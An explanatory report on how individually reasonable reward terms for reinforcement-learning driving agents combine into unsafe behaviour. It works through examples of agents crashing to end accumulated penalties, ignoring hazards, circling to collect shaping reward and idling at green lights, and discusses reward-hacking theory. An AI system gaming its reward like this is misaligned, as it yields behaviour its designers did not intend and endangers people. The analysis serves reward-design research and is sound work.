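# Whether Sensible Reward Terms Can Combine into Unsafe Behaviour in Learned Driving Agents

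## How a driving reward is put together, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earned high scores. Researchers working on self-driving cars usually build the reward by adding separately designed terms, such as points for progress towards the destination, deductions for a jerky ride or drifting out of lane, and a large penalty for a collision. Each term looks reasonable on its own, but the program may still learn to drive dangerously, either because dangerous driving earns the highest total or because the learning process finds it early and never moves away from it.

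### Learning from a score

Training changes the policy, the rule that chooses the car's action in each situation. In current work the policy is a neural network, sometimes a small one. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies of roughly 600,000 parameters that pick one of 91 actions (seven accelerations combined with thirteen steering angles) ten times per simulated second. The agent receives a reward, positive or negative, after every step, and the total over a drive is the return. Because traffic differs between drives, training seeks the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the drives it might face.

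Most researchers also discount, so that rewards far in the future count for less. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, write the return as

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With ten steps a second and γ at 0.99, a penalty ten seconds ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. At 0.9 it all but vanishes. A general overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the factor two jobs: it keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end, and it stands for an assumed chance of 1 − γ that the interaction stops at the next step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, regard discounting as an aid to the learning algorithm and leave it out when they work out which of two drives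 a reward prefers.

An untrained policy crashes constantly, so nearly all training happens in simulators. A popular one is CARLA, an open-source program that models city streets, highways, weather, traffic, and the car's cameras and other sensors. Simulators also run much faster than real time. Distelzweig and colleagues trained each network for 100 billion steps in about 20 hours, which is over 300 years of driving at a tenth of a second per step.

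A termination rule decides when a training drive ends, after which the policy receives no more rewards or penalties. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA and lists the common triggers: a collision, straying from the lane, running a red light, arriving, running out of time, or standing still for about 30 to 60 seconds. The rule is part of what the policy learns to optimise. If the rest of a drive would bring mostly penalties, the policy gains by ending it early, even by crashing if the collision penalty is smaller than the penalties still to come. If the rest would bring mostly rewards, a crash forfeits them as well as incurring its stated penalty. Papers often leave out such details. Of ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount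 factor, termination conditions and step length.

### What goes into the sum

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort driving terms into four groups.

Safety terms mostly penalise collisions. The simplest version deducts a fixed amount for any crash, so it penalises a scrape in a car park as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Other versions scale the penalty with the square of the impact speed, or apply one whenever the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course) drops below a threshold. Progress terms reward distance covered, speed or arrival, or deduct a little for every time step. Comfort terms penalise strong acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Traffic-rule terms cover staying in lane, speed limits and right of way.

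The groups are conventions, and surveys classify the same term differently. Zhu and Zhao put distance from the lane centre under traffic rules, while Delavari and colleagues put it under safety. The groups can also conflict. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a penalty for hard braking, which papers include for comfort, can work against safety.

Most of the rewards in their review simply add the terms. Others multiply each by a weight first:

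reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

Reward terms without explicit weights can still count unequally, because their units affect their size. For example, measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second makes a speed term count 3.6 times as much. Because the return is a sum over steps, a policy's total return is the weighted sum of its returns on each term, with the same weights.

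*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses a reward with four parts: the distance gained along the lane since the last step, the current speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, a deduction for distance from the lane centre, and a bonus or penalty at the end of the drive. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the distance gained is also a measure of speed, and the first two parts reward nearly the same thing. Knox and colleagues advise designers to look for such overlaps, which make it harder to see how strongly the total reward encourages one behaviour.

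Distelzweig and colleagues used a longer reward with nine terms, modelled on the one in GigaFlow, an earlier large-scale training project. The table sorts the main terms of their reward into the four groups and gives the fixed weights used in one version of their training.

| Group | What triggers the term | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision | −3.0, and a further −0.1 per unit of speed |
| Safety | Leaving the road | −3.0 |
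| Progress | Reaching the goal | +1.0 |
| Progress | Moving along the lane above a minimum speed | at most +0.0025 per second |
| Comfort | Exceeding a limit on acceleration or jerk | −0.05 per limit, at every step |
| Traffic rules | Driving in reverse | −0.005 per second |

The size of each reward term matters only relative to the others. The penalty for a collision is at least as large as the reward for three arrivals. An agent that spends six seconds above one comfort limit also loses 3.0 points, the same as the fixed part of the collision penalty. Few people would choose that trade-off if asked directly, and it is hard to spot in a list of coefficients.

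Some terms, such as a reward for staying in the middle of the lane, do not measure anything people want from a trip. Researchers call these shaping terms. To speed up learning, they reward a way of driving, while the other terms measure outcomes. A collision or an arrival produces a reward at most once per drive, and an untrained policy may never arrive, so a term that produces a reward at every step gives the learning algorithm more feedback. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) describes its progress term as goal-directed guidance that matters most early in training.

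### Three meanings of "individually sensible"

Whether sensible terms can add up to unsafe driving depends on what "sensible" means, and three readings are possible.

On the loosest reading, a term is sensible if it rewards something people want more of or penalises something they want less of. Progress, comfort and collision avoidance all qualify. But these goals compete, and carelessly chosen weights will make the agent balance them badly, so on this reading sensible terms clearly can combine into unsafe behaviour.

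Under a stricter reading, if two drives match in every other respect that people care about, the one that scores higher on the term should be the better drive. Some common terms fail this test. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a car rewarded for distance travelled can collect the reward while heading away from its destination; rewarding distance along the planned route fixes this. A term can also pass the test and still encourage danger, because drives on a real road seldom differ in only one respect. For example, the faster of two drives usually also leaves less time to brake.

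On the strictest reading, a term is sensible if the best policy for a reward made up of that term alone is safe. A collision penalty passes this test rather trivially. *DriveMind* (2025) observes that when a collision penalty is the whole reward, the best strategy is often to stay put. A reward for speed generally fails, but it can pass if a collision ends the drive, because a crash then forfeits any further speed reward.

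This last reading makes the question hard. When a term's best policy is dangerous by itself, an engineer can find the danger by examining that term, and knows what to repair. If every term passes, any danger in the total reward must come from the combination, so examining the terms one at a time won't reveal it. Actual driving rewards rarely meet this strict condition in full, which limits what experiments on them can show about such cases.

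The reading of the question also depends on what counts as safe. Driving is unsafe when it exposes people inside or outside the car to more risk of harm than a competent, careful driver would. A car that never leaves its parking space is useless but not unsafe, because it adds to nobody's risk. Stopping in a live motorway lane is unsafe, and *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives "dangerous stoppage" the same 10-point penalty as a collision or leaving the road.

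Performance scores often merge the two failures. The benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues gives a drive zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or does not reach its goal. In its harder scenarios with rule-based traffic, a simple lane-following planner caused collisions in 1.7 per cent of cases and reached the goal in 15.4 per cent, for a score of about 15 out of 100. A learned policy reached the goal in 80.2 per cent and scored about 47, but it caused collisions in 4.0 per cent, more than twice the simple planner's rate.

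### Interactions and their look-alikes

In this report, an interaction is unsafe behaviour that appears when reward terms are combined but that no term produces alone. Three ordinary faults can cause the same behaviour on the road.

A faulty term scores the wrong thing even by itself. For example, some designers deduct points for changing lanes, which Knox and colleagues observe discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian room.

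If a weight is wrong, the terms measure the right things but trade them off badly. Suppose a car is stuck behind an obstacle that blocks its lane, and it loses 0.1 points for every second of waiting and 10 points for a collision, which ends the drive. If the wait would last longer than 100 seconds, the car scores higher by driving into the obstacle. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss a case of this kind and blame both how the designers formulated the terms and how they combined them. Knox and colleagues, who had raised the case earlier, found that most of the published rewards they could test gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car left parked.

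If a reward has no term for something that matters, the agent's score doesn't depend on it. For example, if the reward penalises only collisions, a car that passes a cyclist with about ten centimetres to spare scores the same as one that leaves two metres.

Two reward terms can interact to favour an unsafe action that neither would favour alone. For example, a delivery van might half block the lane. The car can safely wait behind it, which scores best on a lane-centring term, or safely pull fully into the next lane once that is clear, which scores best on a progress term. It can also squeeze past without leaving its lane, close to a door that might open. Squeezing past ranks second on each term, but with suitable numbers it has the highest total reward.

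A sceptic could object that this reward lacks a term for clearance, or that a heavier collision penalty would have prevented the unsafe behaviour. The objection is serious, because adding a term or changing a weight will often fix an interaction between terms too. Much of the disagreement in the literature is about whether to call such a failure a missing term, a badly chosen weight or an interaction.

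The van is a case of interaction in the objective, because the policy with the highest return under the summed reward is unsafe. Even a flawless learning algorithm would arrive at it. In an interaction in training, the highest-return policy is safe, but the combined terms lead learning to settle on a bad one. For example, a policy early in training may crash nearly every time it moves. Under a progress reward and a heavy collision penalty, the best policy drives well and collects the progress reward, but every early attempt to move lowers the return, so learning can stall at standing still. Knox and colleagues call this a conservative local optimum, meaning that every small change to the policy lowers the return, although a very different policy would earn much more. A car that stands still is unsafe in some places and merely useless in others.

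If the interaction is in the objective itself, the final reward has to change. For an interaction that arises in training, it may be enough to adjust the reward during training and leave its final form alone. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* similarly varies the multipliers on its collision, goal and progress terms over the course of training.

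The four views below are this report's interpretation of papers by researchers who have seldom argued these points with one another directly. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute much of the danger to adding the terms together, because a plain sum cannot put safety ahead of progress when the two conflict. Knox and colleagues blame badly chosen terms and weights, and hold that trade-offs between correctly weighted outcomes are desirable. A more optimistic view, based on very large training runs, is that a plain sum works well enough if the policy has practised in a broad enough range of conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, as described by Zhu and Zhao, propose taking safety out of the sum and imposing it as a hard constraint outside the learning.

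## Why the best policy for a sum can be one that no single term favours

For a fixed policy, adding reward terms together introduces nothing new, since the total return is just the weighted sum of the returns on each term. If J(π) stands for the expected return of a policy π under the whole reward, and J₁(π), J₂(π) and so on for its expected returns on the separate terms, then

J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + …

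This is exact, even for terms as closely linked as speed and collisions, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) adds the condition that all the terms share a discount factor.

Any interaction between terms in the objective therefore has to come from the choice between policies. Each term gives one ranking of the possible policies, and the sum gives another. The policy that ranks first under the sum may not rank first under any single term.

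### Three policies and two terms

Imagine that a car can follow only three policies, and that two reward terms score them like this:

| Policy | First term | Second term | Total with weights w and 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Policy C totals 6 at every weight w. It beats A when w is below 0.6 and B when w is above 0.4, so C has the highest total at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, although it scores highest on neither term. Squeezing past the delivery van was an example of this.

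If C is the unsafe policy, a small change in the weight w can determine whether the best policy is unsafe. The best policy is B at w = 0.39, with a total of 6.1, and C at w = 0.41, with a total of 6. A designer who tested the car at the first setting and then raised the weight slightly to make the car less timid would get different driving behaviour, while the best achievable return would barely change. Real policies differ more gradually than these three, but some driving choices, such as whether to overtake, are close to all-or-nothing.

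The opposite problem appears if C scores 4 on each term. The better of A and B always totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects C. That matters if people want a compromise like C, say moderate speed with moderate comfort, rather than the extremes of A and B. The threshold is 5 because a car that followed A on half its drives and B on the other half would average 5 on each term, and a weighted sum never selects a policy that such a mixture beats on both terms.

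Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues (2023) worked on this limit in *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, using a driving simulator called DeepDrive Zero. They split its reward, a weighted sum, into distance to the destination, arrival, g-force and jerk, plus collisions and lane violations in the harder scenarios. Their version returns a list of scores instead of a total. This lets one look for the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. If A, B and C are the only policies, a C that scores 4 and 4 is on the front, along with A and B.

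To select C, the designer needs a rule other than a weighted sum, such as taking the lower of the two scores, which gives A and B zero and C 4. With a non-linear rule, the designer must also choose whether to apply it to each drive or to the averages over many drives. The car that alternates between A and B averages 5 on both scores, so it beats C when the rule is applied to averages, but it gets zero on each separate drive. Ajridi and colleagues point out that the two methods agree for any linear rule but can favour different policies for a non-linear one. They mainly use averages. For safety, applying the rule to each drive seems closer to what people care about, since a fleet is not driving moderately if half its cars drive recklessly and half hardly move.

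Non-linear rules also complicate learning, because the best next action can depend on the rewards already collected. In an example from Ajridi and colleagues, the rule is the sum of the squared scores, and an agent must choose between gaining (5, 1) and (3, 4). For an agent starting from zero, (5, 1) is better, by 26 to 25. An agent that has already earned (1, 5) should take (3, 4), which brings its total to 97 instead of 72. The policy therefore needs its running scores as an input, and part of the appeal of a plain sum is that it avoids this requirement.

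### A hazard worth braking for

The next example uses invented numbers. A car can still earn 10 points for progress when it approaches a hazard, such as a ball rolling out between parked cars. If it carries on, it has a 0.02 probability of colliding. Braking hard removes that risk but loses 0.05 points of progress and incurs a comfort penalty of 0.5. A collision ends the drive, which forfeits the remaining progress, and the jolt incurs the same comfort penalty.

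| Expected loss | Brake hard | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.05 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 |
| Comfort | 0.50 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.21 |

A car trained on progress alone would brake, because it loses 0.05 by braking and 0.20 by carrying on. A car trained on comfort alone would never set off, because standing still incurs no penalty, and this is safe if the car is parked somewhere sensible. A car trained on the sum drives and does not brake. Each term passes the strictest test from the previous section, which requires the best policy for that term alone to be safe, but the best policy for their sum is unsafe.

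The obvious reply is that the reward has no collision penalty. Adding one of 10 points, as much as the whole remaining journey is worth, raises the expected loss from carrying on to 0.41, which is still less than 0.55. So there are now three terms, each with a safe best policy, and the car still does not brake. For a collision penalty P, carrying on costs 0.21 + 0.02P, and braking becomes the better choice when

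0.21 + 0.02P > 0.55, which means P > 17.

If the hazard is ten times less likely to cause a collision, with a probability of 0.002, carrying on costs 0.021 + 0.002P. The penalty must then exceed 264.5. (At that probability the progress term no longer favours braking on its own either, since carrying on costs it 0.02 and braking 0.05.) In general, for a collision probability p, the car brakes only if

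P > 0.55/p − 10.5

and no fixed penalty satisfies this for every p. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition* makes the general point: *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that scaling and adding rewards does not create strict priorities, because a low-priority term on a large enough scale can still override a high-priority one. Very large penalties also make learning noisier.

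Nobody wants a car to brake hard for a one-in-a-billion risk, so some threshold is reasonable, but it should worry a designer that the comfort term raises it. A car trained on progress alone brakes for any hazard with a collision probability above 0.5 per cent. Adding the comfort term, still without a collision penalty, raises that threshold to about 5.2 per cent. Doubling the comfort penalty to 1 also raises the collision penalty needed to make the car brake at a probability of 0.02 from 17 to 41.5. An engineer who adjusts the comfort weight to give passengers a smoother ride therefore also changes how much collision risk the car accepts, even though the collision term stays the same.

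The illustration is less clear-cut than the three policies. Comfort alone is safe only because the best way to avoid jolts is to stay parked. Among policies that drive at all, carrying on scores higher on comfort, by 0.01 to 0.50. Someone inclined to blame individual terms could fairly say that the comfort term already favoured the dangerous choice, and that the progress term only made driving score better than staying parked. A different design would count only jolts that had no safety purpose.

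### When a crash ends a losing drive

The car stuck behind an obstacle gained by crashing because the collision put an end to its losses. A car with nothing in its way can face the same incentive. Suppose it loses 0.1 points for every time step, earns 5 for arriving and loses 20 for a collision, which ends the drive. With 300 steps still to go, driving on safely earns

−0.1 × 300 + 5 = −25

and crashing at once earns −20. The best policy is to crash, even though the road is clear and the destination within reach.

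Crashing scores higher than driving on only if more than 250 steps remain. At ten steps a second, the reward therefore favours driving on for a 20-second drive but crashing for a 30-second one, so tests on short routes would miss the problem. Discounting can also hide it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 300 time penalties in the 30-second drive shrink to a total of about 9.5 points and the arrival bonus to about 0.25, so driving on scores roughly −9.3 and beats crashing.

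If a collision ends the drive, a car scored only on elapsed time does best by crashing immediately, so the time penalty is unsafe even by itself. The arrival bonus and the collision penalty are supposed to prevent this, but they are too small on long drives. One fix is to also penalise a crashed car for the time steps it skipped. The crash then loses 50 points, and driving on scores better again.

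### Why separate best scores do not add up

A designer might hope to anticipate trouble by finding the best achievable return on each term and adding the results. With non-negative weights, that gives only an upper limit:

max J(π) ≤ w₁ max J₁(π) + w₂ max J₂(π) + …

The right-hand side allows a different policy for each term, while the car can follow only one. In the three-policy example with equal weights, the best total is 6, while the separate best scores add up to 10. The two sides are equal only if one policy is best on every term. Any policy that maximises the sum is then also best on every term, so an interaction in the objective requires terms that do not all share a best policy.

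Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined what happens when an agent's design does not account for this gap. Their agent is made of subagents, each with its own reward function. For every available action, each subagent supplies a Q-value, its estimate of the return on its own reward if the agent takes that action now. A central arbitrator adds the Q-values for each action and selects the action with the highest total.

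Whether the agent finds the best policy for the sum depends on which learning algorithm the subagents use. With Q-learning, a standard algorithm, each subagent calculates as though it would control every later action, and the agent as a whole learns a policy that is not the best for the sum. Russell and Zimdars named this mistaken assumption the illusion of control. If the subagents use Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent really takes next, the agent reaches the best policy.

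Laroche and colleagues show how the illusion can stop an agent from moving. In their simplest example, the agent can go to either of two goals, which ends the episode, or stay where it is. Suppose each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Going to a goal has a total Q-value of 1. Staying put has a total of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each subagent's Q-value assumes that the agent will go to that subagent's goal on the next step. The calculation is the same at the next step, so the agent never moves. With two equal goals, this happens whenever the discount factor is above one half. Random tie-breaking does not help, because staying put has a strictly higher total.

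The researchers saw the same thing in Pac-Boy, a maze game in which the player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. Each possible fruit location had its own subagent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player walked to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, which it then dodged perfectly. With a factor of 0.4, it collected the fruit almost optimally. But the lower factor also shrinks the value of distant rewards, and this version did much worse when the researchers added random noise to the reward signal. In their preferred remedy, each subagent estimates its return under the whole agent's policy. They prove that this leads to the best policy for the sum if every subagent sees the full state, and in Pac-Boy it performed almost optimally at a discount factor of 0.9.

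An idle car does not necessarily have a conflict in its reward. In Pac-Boy, the best policy for the summed reward collects the fruit, and the fault was in how the agent combined its estimates. A driving agent risks the same fault if it combines separately optimised values, but not if it learns one value for the whole sum. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the combined result as a low-fidelity approximation that takes little computation and has no guarantee of optimality.

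Separate values can still be useful if the agent learns them correctly. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) trains one network per reward term, always assuming that the next action will be the one with the highest combined value. The agent then behaves as if it had been trained on the sum, and the separate values help explain why it preferred an action. For the car approaching the hazard, they would show that a comfort loss of 0.50 outweighs everything else.

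### An added term that leaves the best policy alone

Some terms can join a sum without changing which policy is best, whatever the other terms are. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified them while studying shaping terms. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s, a state being the full situation the car is in. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

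F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the ordinary reward. Over a drive through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Everything in the middle cancels, like the sections of a folding telescope, and leaves

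γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The policy cannot affect Φ(s₀), because the starting state comes before its first action. If the potential is zero wherever a drive ends, the other part is zero. Every policy's expected return from a given start then falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the policies' ranking does not change. In his lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

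The proof needs the potential to depend only on the state, and the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the return. It also needs the potential to be zero when an episode ends, which is the easiest condition to overlook in driving. For example, if the potential is 1 point per 100 metres of route covered and there is no discounting, a car that crashes after 600 metres has collected 6 points of shaping reward. If the crashed state has a potential of zero, the car loses all 6 on the last step. If the designer leaves the potential at 6, the car keeps them, and crashing at 600 metres earns more shaping reward than stopping safely at 300.

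Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other form of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, because any other shaping term changes it for some environment and original reward. They traced several well-known shaping failures to terms of the wrong form.

In the best-known failure, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a goal. Their first experiments rewarded the rider for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. They report, in a passage that Klassen reproduces, that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point. The rider earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and could ride the rest without a penalty.

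Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a simple example. Each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the pair gains 1 point, and an agent with unlimited time scores more by repeating it than by finishing. Potential-based shaping adds 3 points for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. The pair then loses 2 points, as it did before the shaping. No closed loop can gain points from the shaping term, because the potential is the same at the end of the loop as at the start.

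The bicycle's shaping term was faulty by itself, since circling would be the best policy even if that term were the whole reward. The fault is easy to miss because rewarding movement towards a goal sounds harmless, and such a term may appear to work. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, so a designer who watches only the early training curves may conclude that the shaping helped.

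A good potential estimates how much return is still available from each state. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if the potential exactly equalled the best achievable return. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the steps remaining roughly, as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. A designer could likewise base a car's potential on the expected time to the destination.

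Many driving terms cannot be written as potential-based shaping without losing their purpose. A comfort penalty is meant to lower the total score, but a potential-based version would cancel out. Applied to lane position, potential-based shaping subtracts reward when a car drifts from the centre and adds it back when the car returns, so weaving has no net effect on the score over a whole drive. Because the shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, if that policy ignores the hazard under the original sum, it will still ignore it after shaping. Knox and colleagues caution that "safe" reward shaping, in the technical literature, means shaping that does not harm learning and does not refer to harm to people.

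### When raising one reward can lower another

Shaping theory asks whether the best policy changes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a more demanding question, which is whether any improvement on one reward could be a step backwards on another. They call two reward functions hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

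J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Usually the first reward is the one the agent trains on and the second represents what people want. Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress in training but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and training on one can never lower the other.

Their introductory example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic than to cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, omitting rooms is harmless only if they are together worth no more to the owner than any single room that remains.

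With a finite set of policies, like the robot's eight possible choices of rooms, some useful unhackable pair of rewards always exists. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set includes every policy that picks its actions with some randomness, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This follows from the additivity this section began with. A policy's expected return is a sum over situations and actions, with each reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. If two such sums have different relative rewards, some small change to the policy will always raise one and lower the other. The problem remains even among policies that are already close to the best.

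A driving reward is hackable with respect to its own collision term if some change in driving raises the weighted sum while increasing collision losses. Such a change exists unless the sum ranks policies exactly as the collision term does. Nearly any sum that includes something besides safety allows this, so almost all driving rewards are hackable in this sense, and hackability alone cannot distinguish good rewards from bad ones.

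The three policies show that a reward can be hackable even when successful training would find the policy people like best. Suppose people value both terms equally but the designer sets the weights at 0.45 and 0.55. Among A, B and C alone, the two sets of weights are unhackable, since people are indifferent between A and B. Now add a policy D that follows A on nine drives in ten and C on the tenth, averaging 9.6 on the first term and 0.6 on the second. People prefer D to B, by 5.1 to 5, while the designer's reward scores B higher, by 5.5 to 4.65. This reversal makes the two sets of weights hackable, yet C is still the best policy under both. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

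*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, sets a less strict standard, based on comparison with a baseline policy such as typical human driving. The training reward must first correlate with the true reward when the car follows the baseline. It is hackable if the best policy under it earns less true reward than the baseline does. A slightly wrong weight is usually acceptable by this standard, but the hazard example can still fail. If people set the penalty for a collision at 1,000 points and typical drivers brake, the drivers lose 0.55 at the hazard, while the best policy for progress and comfort keeps driving and loses an expected 20.21.

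## The view that adding terms together creates the danger

Like Abouelazm and colleagues, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) blame the plain sum, and their paper *CaRL* presents the strongest experimental case against it. They argue that designers have to tune the trade-offs between summed terms delicately, that the sum creates local optima where learning stalls, and that it allows shortcuts, or unintended ways to collect reward. They worry mainly that these problems keep training from scaling up, and only some of their examples involve danger to other road users.

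### Why driving rewards grew so many terms

Early experiments used very simple rewards. A car on an empty street might earn points for forward speed, and the drive ended when it made a serious mistake. Jaeger and colleagues report that such rewards worked for lane keeping, indoor navigation and racing on an empty track, but that several groups found them inadequate once other vehicles were moving around. One of those groups, Wurman and colleagues (2022), built Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that beat champion players of a racing video game. With rivals on the track, the penalty for contact has to be balanced. If it is too small, ramming can increase the agent's total reward, and if it is too large, the agent may never risk overtaking.

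Designers responded by adding terms that give feedback at every step. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) rewarded a car in CARLA for staying close to a desired speed and lane position. Their agents weaved around the lane centre because this earned almost as much as holding a steady line, so the researchers added a third term for pointing in the right direction. According to Jaeger and colleagues, this became the dominant reward design for the best reinforcement learning agents in CARLA.

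### The Roach reward, term by term

A popular descendant is Roach, a driving policy from *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021), trained to teach camera-based policies by example. Roach itself receives a bird's-eye map of the road and traffic directly from the simulator instead of camera images. Its reward at each step is the sum of four terms, shown here with the points a car would get in three situations.

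| Term | Points at each step | Waiting at a red light | Waiting at a green light | Clumsy driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1, minus a sixth for every m/s above or below the desired speed | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Position | −0.5 per metre from the centre of the route | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Heading | −1 per radian away from the direction of the route | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering has changed noticeably since the last step | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
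| Total | | 1.00 | 0 | 0.27 |

The waiting car has stopped straight in its lane. The clumsy driver is driving at 4 m/s on a clear road, 40 centimetres off centre and about 6 degrees off course, and is adjusting the wheel.

The desired speed on a clear road is 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. Hand-written rules detect obstacles ahead, including vehicles, pedestrians, stop signs and red lights, and lower the desired speed towards zero as the car approaches them. A car standing at a red light is therefore at exactly the desired speed and earns a full point per step, the same as a car driving perfectly. No term in the sum rewards distance covered or arrival.

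A fifth term applies when a drive ends. A collision, or running a red light or stop sign, subtracts 1 point plus the car's speed in metres per second, for a total of 7 points at full speed. Straying more than 3.5 metres from the route or standing still for more than 90 seconds subtracts 1 point. These penalties are small compared with the future reward a car loses when its drive ends. At Roach's discount factor of 0.99, a car that earned the full point at every step forever would have a return of 100.

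### Waiting at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt Roach for a newer, harder version of CARLA's benchmark. After about 2 million steps of training, they found a policy standing still at a green light. They explain that CARLA's traffic lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. A stationary car earns a full point per step while the light is red and nothing while it is green. If the car waits through the green phase, the light soon turns red and it earns the full reward again. Driving on can earn just as much, but only if the car drives well and hits nothing.

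Suppose, for illustration, that the light is green for 5 seconds and red for 30, with ten time steps a second. When it turns green, the discounted return from staying at the light indefinitely is about 59. A flawless driver who sets off can expect 100, so the best policy is to drive. The clumsy driver in the table can expect only 27, even without ever crashing, so a policy that still drives that badly gets a higher return by waiting.

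The terms for position, heading and steering cause this reversal. On the speed term alone, the clumsy driver would score 67 on average, and waiting would still score 59. Crashes can also cause the reversal, since even a driver with perfect speed and steering does worse than waiting if it crashes more than about once every 16 seconds, as a beginner may well do.

The 90-second limit on standing still does little to deter such a long wait, because the penalty is 900 steps away when the wait begins and discounting shrinks it to about a ten-thousandth of its full size. A car could also avoid the penalty by creeping forward now and then to reset the timer.

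In many training runs, the agent eventually learns not to wait at green lights. This suggests that the waiting comes from an interaction in training, because the agent found a better policy under the same reward. But the habit does not vanish entirely. Jaeger and colleagues show a fully trained policy that slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s once past it. They suspect that slowing down improves the car's chance of catching the next red light.

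If they are right, the slowing looks more like an interaction between terms in the objective, because learning had settled and the reward still favoured driving slowly. A flawless driver earns no more at a red light than on a clear road, but one that always loses some reward to steering corrections and occasional crashes earns its highest and most reliable reward while stopped at a red. Ordinary caution would look much the same, though, since the light might change and running a red is heavily penalised. Lengthening the red phase while leaving the green phase alone could distinguish the two. A policy that slows down to catch reds should then slow down more, while a cautious one has no new reason to.

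### The batch-size experiment

The central experiment in *CaRL* varies how much driving goes into each update of the policy. Jaeger and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the same learning algorithm that Roach's designers used. PPO collects a stretch of driving, splits it into mini-batches, and adjusts the network slightly after each one. A larger mini-batch averages over more driving, which makes each adjustment less noisy. Large training runs depend on larger mini-batches because they let many processors share the work.

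They compared Roach's reward with a simpler one, which rewards only progress along the route and ends the drive at a serious infraction. For each combination of reward and mini-batch size, they trained five policies from different random starting points (seeds) and evaluated each policy three times. The test used 36 routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long with 5 to 21 hazardous situations.

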